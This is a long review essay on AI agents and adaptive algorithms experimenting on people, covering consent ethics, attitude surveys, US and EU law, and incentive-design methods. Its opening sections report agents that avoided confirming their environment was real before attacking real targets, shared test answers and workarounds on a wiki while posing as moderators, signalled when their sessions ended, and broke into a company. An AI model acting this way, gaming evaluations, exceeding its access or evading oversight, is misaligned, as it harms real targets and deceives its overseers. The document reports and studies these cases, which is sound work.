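Claude Mythos 5, in the September set, did less to find out whether its surroundings were real. When it met signs that the internet was real, it several times noted that its next step would work either way, which left it no reason to investigate further. Anthropic then re-ran parts of the record with increasingly strong hints that the surroundings were real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. An agent trying to finish its task therefore has a reason to avoid such proof, much as the simulated child who wanted to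 be a banker avoided asking parents who would both say "doctor".

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the July incident using simulated copies of the original exercise. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

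More curiosity might have helped in these cases. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed an attack on it and almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic re-ran the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Asking the people in charge would have been very useful, provided that somebody was there to answer.

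Agents that appear to belong to OpenAI went furthest in studying their situation. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that they left on a small German wiki run by volunteers. Their tasks involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around restrictions. Some tried to predict which questions would come next, and some set up signals that would show when their sessions ended.

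As far as the posts show, nobody had asked the agents to seek this information. They were investigating the system that was running and testing them, not the volunteers, who were an obstacle. The agents posed as moderators of the site, and when the real moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup, according to Fortune (2026). Willison infers from the messages that the tasks had a time limit and that the agents were leaving one another answers to finish in time.

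The activity stopped after the wiki received visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that the company had noticed. The public heard about it only in September, from Von Arx and colleagues.

A separate group of OpenAI agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also had a shared message board. Fortune (2026) reports from OpenAI's account that 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from the hardest 22% of their assignments. Agents exploring for the sake of knowledge would have had no obvious reason to focus so heavily on the tasks they were failing.

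### Has an agent run its own experiment on people?

Agents have run studies on people when told to. In 2025 AI Digest, a project that lets the public watch AI agents at work, asked a group of agents to design, run and write up an experiment with human participants. The agents got 39 people to fill in a questionnaire but left out the experimental condition, so there was nothing to compare. Agents have improved so much since then that this failure is a poor guide to what they could do now. The episode is an even poorer guide to what they would choose to do, because they were told to run the experiment.

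The delivery app's software and the recommender systems also ran trials on people, but engineers had programmed them to explore. GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden code came closer to an unprompted experiment, but it probed software rather than people. None of these published cases shows an agent that, without being told to explore or run a study, acted on people or an organisation to learn how they would react.

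That absence is weak evidence, because even the most thorough search so far was not designed to find small experiments. It covered about 481 million of Anthropic's own records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those for incidents as serious as the break-ins. This would find a model attacking a company, but could miss one that asked a customer an odd question, or sent two suppliers different offers to see which would complain. The recipients would probably not notice either, since such messages look like ordinary business and 20 million LinkedIn members failed to notice an experiment for years.

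An agent's own explanation can't settle why it acted either. When Anthropic's models attacked real targets, they wrote in their reasoning that the targets were simulated, and Anthropic initially believed that this was why they had attacked. After closer study, it regretted having relied so heavily on what the models wrote.

Investigators could test an agent's motives by re-running an incident from just before the agent contacts somebody, and giving it in advance the information the contact would have produced. An agent seeking only information would then have no reason to send the message, but one seeking a signature, a password or a sale would still send it.

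## Whether people must consent to being experimented on

The shoppers, forum members and website owners in these cases had no say in whether to take part. A doctor who wants to test a new drug normally has to ask each patient first, and many critics think that companies, universities and AI developers should do the same. Others argue that companies change their products for everyone all the time without asking, and that an untested change can do more harm than a test.

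### The case for asking first

The Belmont Report, which a US government commission published in 1979, is the best-known statement of the ethics of research on people. It followed public anger over the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials observed Black men with syphilis for four decades without treating them. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them, and protecting those who can't decide for themselves. Beneficence means limiting harm and weighing it against the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly. In a 2016 talk, Bird and colleagues applied these principles to users of software that runs its own experiments.

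An experimenter uses one person partly for the benefit of others. In the example of the two messages, whoever receives message B loses a little on average so that later people can get the better message. Many people would accept such a loss if asked, but respect for persons means the choice is theirs. This argument applies even if nobody gets hurt, so it applies to Facebook's News Feed experiment even though the average effect was tiny.

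The burdens may also fall on people who can't easily refuse. Joh (2025) describes the police's adoption of new surveillance algorithms as uncontrolled experiments on human subjects. The tools often work poorly, they lead to more stops and a heavier police presence, and many of them are used in low-income communities of colour, whose residents can't opt out. Linnet Taylor's examples in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) include biometric and payment systems being tested in refugee camps, and African mobile-money customers whom phone companies offer to other firms as test users. People who depend on such a system for food or money can hardly say no, so a consent form would do little to protect them. Taylor wants regulators to scrutinise these experiments instead of leaving individuals to protect themselves.

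The Belmont Report also distinguishes research from practice. Practice means doing something solely for the good of a patient or client, with a reasonable expectation that it will work. Research means testing a hypothesis to gain knowledge that applies more widely, usually according to a written protocol. A doctor who changes a patient's drug because the old one isn't working is practising medicine, but one who assigns patients to two drugs at random to find out which works better is doing research, which calls for outside review and normally for consent.

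Companies' experiments don't fit well into either practice or research. A shop that tests prices isn't acting solely for its customers' good, but it is trying to learn about its own sales, not add to general knowledge. A program that always gave people whatever looked best for them would be close to practice. A program that explores is closer to research, because it gives some people an option that looks worse for them in order to benefit later users. A recommender system may switch between the two from one visitor to the next.

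### The case against a general requirement

A company that tests two versions of its product without asking its users could also have given everyone one of those versions without asking. *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) uses the term "A/B illusion" for the belief that running the test is worse than giving everyone the same version.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to three versions of its teaching software. Two versions showed students encouraging messages, and the third showed none. Critics condemned the experiment when the media reported it, although nobody seems to have objected to the earlier software, which had no such messages, and probably nobody would have minded if Pearson had added them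 for everyone. The students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have followed its instincts, added the messages for everyone, and made the software worse.

On this view, imposing an untested policy on everybody is also an experiment, but one from which nobody learns much. Suppose a company with a million users is about to adopt one of two new versions for a year, and one of them is harmful, but it can't tell which. If it guesses, it has an even chance of giving everyone the harmful version for 12 months, so the expected exposure is six million user-months. If it gives each version to half its users for one month and then drops the harmful one, the exposure is half a million user-months.

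Requiring consent can also make the results less useful. People who agree to take part may differ from those who don't, so a policy that works for volunteers may not work for everyone else. In some settings, individual consent is barely possible. A hospital testing whether a poster reminds doctors to wash their hands can't show it only to the doctors who have agreed to see it.

Meyer and colleagues accept some objections to experiments. They agree that it is wrong to assign people to a treatment experts already know is inferior, and that patients may reasonably refuse to let chance decide between two operations with different side effects. Their argument concerns cases where people would find each policy acceptable on its own and nobody knows which is better.

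That leaves out many of the experiments in the earlier sections. The argument assumes that one of the options would have gone ahead anyway, but when the only purpose of an act is to learn from the reaction, the alternative is to leave people alone. The researchers who sent websites false requests for personal data did so only to see the response, and nobody was planning to send them to every website. An assistant that alters a display to find out which computer its user prefers isn't testing a policy either, since it would have no reason to alter the display for everyone.

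The argument also assumes that what the company learns will help the people it experiments on. ZipRecruiter learned that it could charge 2.5 times as much, and OpenAI's A/B test favoured a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. The user-months in the example above fall only if the company can tell which version harms its users and cares enough to drop it.

A policy that applies to everyone is easier to notice than a secret test. Users can complain about it together, journalists can report it, and people who dislike it can leave. In a secret test, each person sees only one version and has nothing to compare it with. LinkedIn's members, for example, could not tell which suggestions the site had left out. Meyer is right that people have consented to neither, but those in a secret test also have less chance to object afterwards. Announcing the test would largely solve this problem without the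 need to ask each user for permission.

### Between always and never

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* says that testing health messages on social media usually carries minimal risk, because most of these tests compare wording or format. For sensitive topics, or methods that people might consider deceptive or manipulative, it suggests that researchers use their own website, where they can ask for consent or explain the experiment afterwards.

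An experiment's average effect isn't enough to judge its risk. A sad news feed may not affect most people but may strongly affect someone who is already depressed, and an experimenter who doesn't know which users are children or in crisis can't exclude them. The risk also depends on what is being tested. Changing the layout of a mental-health chatbot probably matters little, but changing how it responds to someone who mentions suicide could matter a great deal.

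Deception weakens the claim that people consent to experiments by using a service. The dating site OkCupid told some pairs of customers that they were a good match when its algorithm had rated them a bad one. Someone who joins a dating site can expect it to try different ways of finding them a partner, and may not mind, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to receive false information.

A company could also tell everyone that it runs experiments, say roughly what kind, and offer a setting to opt out. This takes less work than asking each person to opt in. Because most people never change a setting, it probably leaves a more typical group in the test, but it gives little protection to those who don't read notices. Advance notice may also spoil a test, since a shopper who knows that today's price is a trial might wait for a lower one.

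In that case the experimenter can explain afterwards. Zhan and colleagues did this with the people whose personal information their chatbots had drawn out, and let them withdraw their data. An explanation doesn't undo a loss, but a shop could also refund the difference to customers who had paid a higher price in a test. The Zurich researchers also wrote to the forum's moderators after their experiment, but by then members had confided in invented people.

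Some experiments affect people who have no relationship with the experimenter. When an autonomous car edges into the next lane to test how another driver reacts, that driver has not agreed to the test and has no settings page for opting out. An experimenter can get permission from someone in charge of an organisation without warning everyone in it, as when companies hire experts to try to break into their own networks. The Minnesota researchers could have asked the leaders of the Linux project for permission without telling the reviewers which changes were flawed.

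### When a program chooses the tests

All these arrangements assume that somebody can describe the experiment beforehand. Bird and colleagues were concerned with systems whose experiments are harder to describe in advance, and stressed that such systems were coming into use in services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. Microsoft Research's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), which describes the project behind their paper, says there had been very little public debate, even among scientists, about how these experiments work and whom they affect.

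A review committee can read a bandit algorithm's list of options in advance, but which person gets which option depends on data that don't exist yet. Target's program, for example, could fill the seven places on a page from 18 rows of recommendations in about 160 million ways. Nobody could check every layout, so a reviewer has to judge the limits on what the program may choose.

When an ordinary trial ends, the experimenters can tell people what happened and give everyone the better treatment. A program that keeps adjusting has no such end point, so there is no obvious time to explain, and consent given a year ago may cover options that nobody had thought of then. The delivery app's software, for example, ran for seven months after the marketers stopped working on it. One person may also go through thousands of small trials, and nobody would want to answer a request for permission before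 each one.

A randomised trial is fair partly because everyone has the same chance of getting the worse option. A program such as LinUCB uses a larger exploration bonus for kinds of visitor it has little data on, so it may give a minority more of the uncertain options. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a company would have to measure it to know whether it does.

The best reply is that adaptive assignment protects people, because fewer of them get the worse option. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a test of two options. With a fixed even split, 500 get the worse one. An adaptive program might split the first 200 people evenly and then, if the better option is ahead, give it to 80% of the other 800. In that case, 260 people (100 + 160) would get the worse option. This argument is strong when the program measures what matters to the people in the test.

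A bandit program protects people less when it measures something other than their welfare. If it counts clicks, it moves people away from options they don't click on, whether or not those options are bad for them, and it reacts to harm only if the harm shows up quickly in the data. A program that never stops experimenting can also expose more people to the worse option than a test that ends. If an epsilon-greedy program serves a million people and chooses at random between two options 1% of the time, about 5,000 of them get the worse one through exploration alone. A fixed test on 1,000 people, split evenly, would have given it to only 500, provided the test identified the right winner.

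Consent to an adaptive experiment therefore has to cover a range of options. People could agree to a purpose, the kinds of options allowed, a maximum loss and a date when the permission expires. Even this is difficult when an agent plans its own tests, because when it asks for consent it may be unable to predict what it will later test.

### Do people object to experiments, or to what is in them?

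Part of this dispute is about what people object to, which psychologists have studied with surveys. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, mostly Americans recruited online. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections from catheters. One group read that the director would print a safety checklist on the back of every doctor's badge, and another that the director would display it on a poster in every treatment room. A third group read that the director would "run an experiment by randomly assigning patients" to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. The average ratings were 3.93 for the badge, 4.35 for the poster and 2.74 for the experiment. Adding that the hospital would adopt whichever method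 saved more lives made almost no difference.

The descriptions that Meyer and colleagues gave people never mentioned consent. In the four experiments for which they analysed people's explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained that patients hadn't agreed to it or hadn't been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone. Of those who read about a test, 24% objected to "playing with lives", treating people as guinea pigs or otherwise experimenting on them. Only one of the 791 people who read about a policy made this objection.

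Meyer and colleagues call this inconsistent because patients face the same unknown risks either way. They are right if only the risks matter, but someone can consistently hold both opinions if they think a hospital director has the authority to choose safety measures and not to use patients to gather knowledge. The Belmont Report draws a similar distinction between practice and research, although it also recommends that radically new procedures be formally studied early on.

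*Critical condition*, by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, reports the opposite result from six studies of tests run by companies. When participants found all the policies in a test acceptable, they also accepted the test, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they rejected the test too, but less firmly than they rejected the policy.

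According to Simonsohn in Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, people don't mind an employer testing €5 payments to staff who go to the gym, because they don't mind the payments themselves. They do mind a test of fines for staff who stay away, because they object to the fines. Simonsohn thinks Facebook's mistake was to show people sad posts, and that users would have been angrier if it had shown them to everyone.

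### Why the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement is statistical. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) imagine a test that gives people one of two desserts, one containing dairy and the other peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% would object to each dessert but 60% would object to the test, even though nobody in the example dislikes experiments themselves.

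The table applies this reasoning to the seven non-medical scenarios of Meyer and colleagues. It shows what share of participants rated each decision inappropriate.

| Scenario | Policy A for everyone | Policy B for everyone | A and B added together | Test of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
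| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

The test didn't attract clearly more objections than the two policies combined in any scenario. Dislike of the policies could therefore explain all the objections to the tests if different people objected to A and to B, but not if largely the same people objected to both. Meyer and colleagues asked each person about only one decision, so their data don't show how much the two groups overlapped.

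Dietvorst and colleagues therefore asked 99 new participants to rate both policies in every scenario, and used the results to estimate how the original participants would have rated their less preferred policy. The estimated average for that policy was 3.44, and the average for the test was 3.48, so the apparent dislike of experiments disappeared. Meyer's team replied that this was a new exercise with additional data, not the correction of an error.

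This calculation excluded two medical scenarios, the hospital checklist and a choice between blood-pressure drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the wording of these scenarios gave people other reasons to object. In the checklist scenario, the director who ran the test knew of two ways to save lives and withheld one from each patient, while the director who chose posters seemed to have thought only of posters. In the drug scenario, only the doctor who ran the test appeared unsure what to prescribe, and that doctor might have been running a medical trial illegally.

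Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) settled the statistical question in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by asking 1,955 people to rate all three options side by side. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. For genetic testing, the experiment averaged 3.17 and the less preferred policy 3.65. The exception was autonomous vehicles, where the experiment averaged 3.62 and the less preferred policy 3.31. Across the five scenarios, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy.

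Some people therefore dislike experiments as such, at least in some situations. This dislike also appeared in the genetic-testing and retirement scenarios, so problems specific to the medical scenarios can't explain it. But participants were often divided. When they ranked the three options, 44% put the experiment last and 37% put it first.

The Instacart case suggests why both sides can be right. Few people would have complained if a shop had charged everyone $4.39 for eggs, or everyone $4.69. People complained because the test made neighbours pay different prices at the same time. Simonsohn advises companies not to include objectionable policies in their experiments. Following that advice would have prevented OkCupid's false match scores but not Instacart's price tests.

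### Later surveys and real decisions

In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues examined whether people liked experiments more during the coronavirus pandemic, when nobody knew what worked. They surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians between August 2020 and February 2021. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% of participants rated a trial comparing two treatments below both treatments, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. People most favoured trials of new drugs and vaccines. For a comparison of two vaccines, 65% of the public and 58% of clinicians ranked the trial best. Clinicians and the public responded similarly, except that only clinicians were averse to a trial of steroid drugs.

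Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis tried to repeat the earlier findings in seven studies in several Western countries. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they found an aversion to experiments only in an exact copy of one of Meyer's studies. It vanished in the other six, where they changed details such as the tense of the description and the available answers. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, object that the team changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which mattered, and that some of its measures did show an aversion. Long descriptions of hospitals might also have made participants inattentive. In *Reply to Vogt et al* (2024), Mazar's team discusses what it means for a finding to generalise.

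People may object to experiments partly because the people affected haven't consented. Vogt and colleagues mention research that asked people how likely they would be to choose treatment at a hospital running a trial. Patients in that situation can go elsewhere, and respondents showed neither an aversion to the trial nor a preference for it. In separate work, the same group found that people objected less when the description said that patients had consented, but some still objected. *Patients' beliefs regarding informed consent for low-risk pragmatic trials*, by Dal-Ré, Carcas and colleagues, cites evidence that most of the public in the United States and Spain want written consent even for low-risk trials. Consent evidently matters to people, though it isn't their only concern.

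People's judgments of what is inappropriate may also differ from their choices. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, used a German programme that gives poor households vouchers to replace inefficient refrigerators. Officials could send a letter about the money a household would lose by not taking part, put a reminder inside the refrigerator, or randomly assign each household to one of the two. Only 39% of survey participants called the random test the morally best option, but 69% preferred it when asked what an official should do.

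Chlond and colleagues then let 500 other people vote on what would happen to 200 real households, knowing that the researchers would carry out one vote drawn at random. The test got 72% of the votes, and 67% among 75 officials and charity workers who dealt with such programmes. Some voters could later earn money by predicting how the households would respond, which gave them a reason to want good information. Raising their chance of getting this opportunity from 10% to 90% had no clear effect on how they voted.

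This is the best evidence that moral disapproval in a survey doesn't amount to a veto. But the voters were deciding what would happen to other people, and the options were a letter and a reminder. Support in the survey varied widely by subject, with only 8% considering a test morally best for genetic testing, compared with 46% for reducing poverty. *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2025) also found strong support for policy experiments in a representative survey of Dutch voters, especially among those without a firm opinion of the policy. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, May 2026) sets out a plan to find out whether policymakers dislike evaluation itself or distrust the particular study they read about.

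In these surveys' scenarios, a director, a doctor or a company decides to run a test. If a program chooses its own tests, people might judge it more harshly, because no particular person has decided that the risk is acceptable, or more leniently, because it stops using poor options sooner.

### Which experiments the law covers

The main American regulation is the Common Rule, which applies to research on people that participating federal agencies carry out or pay for. A committee called an institutional review board must approve most such studies in advance, and researchers normally need the participants' informed consent. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must explain the study to participants afterwards. The rule already contains most of the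 middle positions on consent. Vogt and colleagues say that boards customarily waive consent for low-risk trials that would be impracticable with it.

The main gap in the Common Rule is that companies don't have to follow it when they pay for their own experiments, as the journal PNAS pointed out about Facebook. Separate Food and Drug Administration rules cover drug and medical device trials, whoever pays for them, and Maryland extends the Common Rule to all research on people in the state. Otherwise, a company's tests of prices, feeds or chatbots usually need no review.

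The definitions of research and human subject leave further gaps. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, which excludes much of what a company does to improve its own product. It would probably also exclude an AI agent trying two messages on a supplier to see which gets a better answer. A human subject is a living individual about whom the researcher obtains information, so a study of how an organisation behaves may have no human subjects. University review boards decided for this reason that the tests on Linux reviewers and website owners weren't research on human subjects.

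Some companies review their own experiments. The law professor Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards" in 2013. After the outcry over its News Feed experiment, Facebook announced a panel of senior researchers, engineers, lawyers and privacy staff to examine sensitive studies. Such a panel can act quickly and knows the product. But the company appoints its members, decides which studies they see and can overrule them, and outsiders rarely learn what the panel has rejected.

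The European Union's AI Act contains an explicit consent requirement. Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. These include systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The developer must get the authorities to approve a test plan, register the test, and normally finish within six months, which can be extended once for another six months. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

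Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent beforehand. The developer has to explain the test's purpose, its duration, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. People can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Police tests are exempt from the consent requirement if asking for consent would make the test impossible and the test has no negative effect on the participants. That exemption covers some of the experiments that worry Joh most.

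Under the Act, these two articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The proposal would also allow real-world tests of more kinds of product, but it would not change when the consent requirement starts.

The requirement wouldn't cover most of the experiments described in earlier sections. News feeds, shopping pages and grocery prices aren't normally high-risk under the Act, and Article 60 concerns tests before a system goes on the market, whereas a bandit algorithm experiments afterwards. Taylor has a related doubt about the EU's "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out AI under supervision. She argues that generative AI is already part of so many applications that it is hard to say where the sandbox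 ends.

In the United States, the DETOUR Act would have come closest to a general rule for online platforms. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in 2019, and versions followed in 2021 and 2023, but none became law. It would have required services with more than 100 million monthly users to get people's informed consent before dividing them into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments. Accepting a service's general terms wouldn't have counted as consent. Each company would also have needed an independent review board to approve such research, and would have had to tell users at least every 90 days about any experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. The user threshold would have exempted ZipRecruiter and the University of Zurich.

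## Ways to limit what an agent tries to find out

Consent and review rules apply to the people who run experiments. Engineers can also change the agent itself, so that it either gains less from what it learns or can learn only in certain ways. Reducing the gain weakens the agent's incentive to run any experiment, including ones its designers never thought of, but can make it worse at its job. Restricting the methods preserves more of the benefit of learning, but the agent still has a reason to use any method the designers forgot to rule out.

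### Checking a design for a reason to learn

Designers first need to know what an agent could gain by finding something out. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for this that requires only a causal influence diagram of the agent's situation. The diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one for its payoff and one for each other relevant fact. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

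In one of their examples, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. A student's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and that affects their grade. The program's payoff is its accuracy, which depends on the grade and the prediction:

race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← prediction

To test whether a fact could be worth knowing, the designer adds an arrow from that fact to the decision and looks for an open path from the fact to the payoff. Anything the agent already knows closes a path that runs through it. Two arrowheads that meet at the same node also close a path, unless the agent knows that node or something it affects. In symbols, knowing $X$ is worthless if

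$$X\perp U_D\mid(\mathrm{Pa}_D\cup\{D\})\setminus\{X\},$$

where $D$ is the decision, $U_D$ stands for the payoffs it can influence, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes, and $\perp$ means that every path between the two sides is closed.

If the program has an applicant's high school, it gains nothing from learning their race, because race can improve its predictions only through what it indicates about the school. If the university hides the school to make the program fairer, race becomes useful. Removing one source of information can therefore give an agent a reason to look for another. For example, a shop's pricing program may have more to gain from testing how each customer reacts to a price if it loses access to purchase histories.

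Everitt and colleagues proved that if every path is closed, the fact is worthless whatever the numbers are. They also proved that if a path is open, the fact is valuable for at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram, though perhaps not for the real numbers.

Probing involves at least two decisions, one that provokes a reaction and a later one that uses it, but this proof covers only one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends it to several decisions, provided that the agent can make each one well without knowing what rule it followed in earlier ones. The designer removes useless arrows into decisions one at a time, because removing one can make another useless. Any observation whose arrow remains could be valuable. The paper applies this test to assistance games and confirms that the assistant can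 gain by observing what the person does.

A diagram can also help distinguish probing from other reasons for provoking a reaction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) states that if every path from a reaction to the payoff runs through one of the agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the reaction is to make it more informative. This applies to a customer's answer to a pointless question, but not to a purchase, which earns money directly.

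These diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and the designer has to know the causal relationships in advance. That knowledge is realistic for a program that orders the rows on a web page, but nobody could draw everything that an agent dealing with a company's suppliers by e-mail might find useful to know.

### Removing one path from the payoff

Once designers find an unwanted incentive, they can change how the agent calculates its reward. For example, a recommender system that is rewarded for each click could gain by changing its users' opinions so that they click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts the user would have made with their original opinions. The system then gains nothing by changing those opinions, as long as the model predicts those clicks accurately.

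Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent values each action $a$ as if the delicate part, $Z$, had developed the way it would have under some default action $\bar a$:

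$$U_{\text{path}}(a)=U\big(a,\,Z_{\bar a}\big).$$

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. If the designer declares the person's position delicate, the agent plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

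Farquhar and colleagues didn't apply the method to probing, but in principle it would work there too. Suppose the designer of an autonomous car declares other drivers' reactions delicate and makes staying in lane the default. The car then values a nudge into the next lane as if the other driver had reacted to a car that stayed in its lane. The nudge would have no information value, so the car would have no reason to make it just to learn how the driver reacts. The car could still learn from a driver who slowed down unprompted.

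An agent with no incentive to change something may still change it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were random. The method makes people safe only if unintended effects on them are usually harmless. The agent must also estimate what would have happened under the default action. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure this, so the designer needs a good simulation or further assumptions.

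### Shortening the horizon

A system that counts only the current person's payoff has no reason to experiment for the benefit of later people. For example, a chatbot that counts only the current conversation has no reason to try something on one customer to learn about the next. It can still gain by asking a question in its first turn, because it can use the answer in later turns.

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter built a short horizon into a 2020 design for a very capable agent. The agent's human operator sits with it in a sealed room, and it counts only the rewards it receives before the operator opens the door. Any influence it gained over the outside world would come too late to increase those rewards.

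The short horizon has to apply to everything that shapes the agent, including how its developers select it. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, each recommender learned from immediate clicks, but every ten steps copies of the most successful systems replaced the least successful ones. This selection favoured systems that made users more predictable over time. A company could accidentally select for long-term influence in the same way if it tested several short-horizon programs and kept the one with the best annual results.

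### Rewarding only useful knowledge

Sadigh and colleagues rewarded their car even for information it couldn't use. In *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy look for an information reward that shrinks once the car has enough.

In one example, a self-driving car doesn't know how altruistic another driver is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can choose a bold manoeuvre, which earns 5 points if the driver gives way and loses 2 if not, or a mild one, which earns 1 point if the driver gives way and 0 if not. The driver gives way to the bold manoeuvre if their altruism is above 5/12, and to the mild one only if it is above 5/6. If the car tries the bold manoeuvre and the driver gives way, the car can earn 5 points every time, and learning more about the driver would not improve its score.

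A reward for information nevertheless gives the car more reason than before to try the mild manoeuvre. The expected information rises from 0.45 to 0.6, because the driver's reaction would further narrow down how altruistic they are. Geary and colleagues propose rewarding "expected reward gain" instead, which measures how much the car's expected payoffs would change. This gain falls from 1.25 to 0.41.

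The measure should fall to zero, since the car has nothing useful left to learn. But it adds up changes in the expected payoff of every manoeuvre, so it still counts information about the mild one, which the car no longer has any reason to choose. The value of information would be zero, because it compares only the best option before and after learning.

Rewarding an agent for expected reward gain can eliminate pointless experiments, but it doesn't always reduce probing and can still encourage dangerous tests. Geary and colleagues simulated a car trying to merge into another driver's lane, preferably in front. With no reward for exploring, the car merged behind immediately. With a reward for information, it tested the driver's reaction but then merged behind even when the driver would have let it in. With expected reward gain, it tested for longer and got in front of the altruistic driver.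 When the driver was selfish, it also tried to force its way in to rule out the last chance of getting ahead, even though it would lose 10 points if the driver refused. On a real road, this test would be frightening.

### Learning only enough to choose well

Agents do a lot of exploring to find the best option, when one nearly as good would be far easier to find. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, illustrate this with a system that has a huge number of options. Each option's payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one trial reveals it exactly.

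Finding the best of a million options takes half a million trials on average. Thompson sampling would try a new option almost every time, because a better one almost certainly remains untried. A system that accepts the first option with a payoff of at least 0.9 needs ten trials on average. Identifying that option takes about 4.7 bits of information, compared with 20 bits for the best option.

Settling for a "good enough" option also works better for the system itself when earlier payoffs count for more than later ones. Suppose each payoff counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and the number of options is unlimited. Thompson sampling then loses 50 points in total compared with always choosing the best option, while a system that settles for a suitable "good enough" level loses at most 10. A company therefore has a selfish reason to adopt this limit, which it lacks for most of the other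 limits.

Designers may not know what level to settle for. In the method of Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, the agent works out its own target, $\tilde A$, by minimising

$$I(\mathcal E;\tilde A)+\beta\,E\big[(\bar r(A_*)-\bar r(\tilde A))^2\big].$$

The first term is the number of bits the agent must learn about its environment $\mathcal E$ to identify the target. The second is the expected squared difference between the average payoff $\bar r$ of the best action $A_*$ and that of the target. The designer chooses only $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent doesn't try to learn anything, and when it is very high, the agent looks for the best action. The agent recalculates its target as it learns. In tests with 50 options, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) found that targets calculated this way offered a substantially better trade-off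 between information and performance than a hand-written rule.

Neither method accounts for what the agent does to people to learn something. The same bit of information can come from asking a harmless question or from cutting off a driver. Seeking less information reduces the number of trials, so it protects people best when each trial carries a similar, small risk.

### Staying close to a known option

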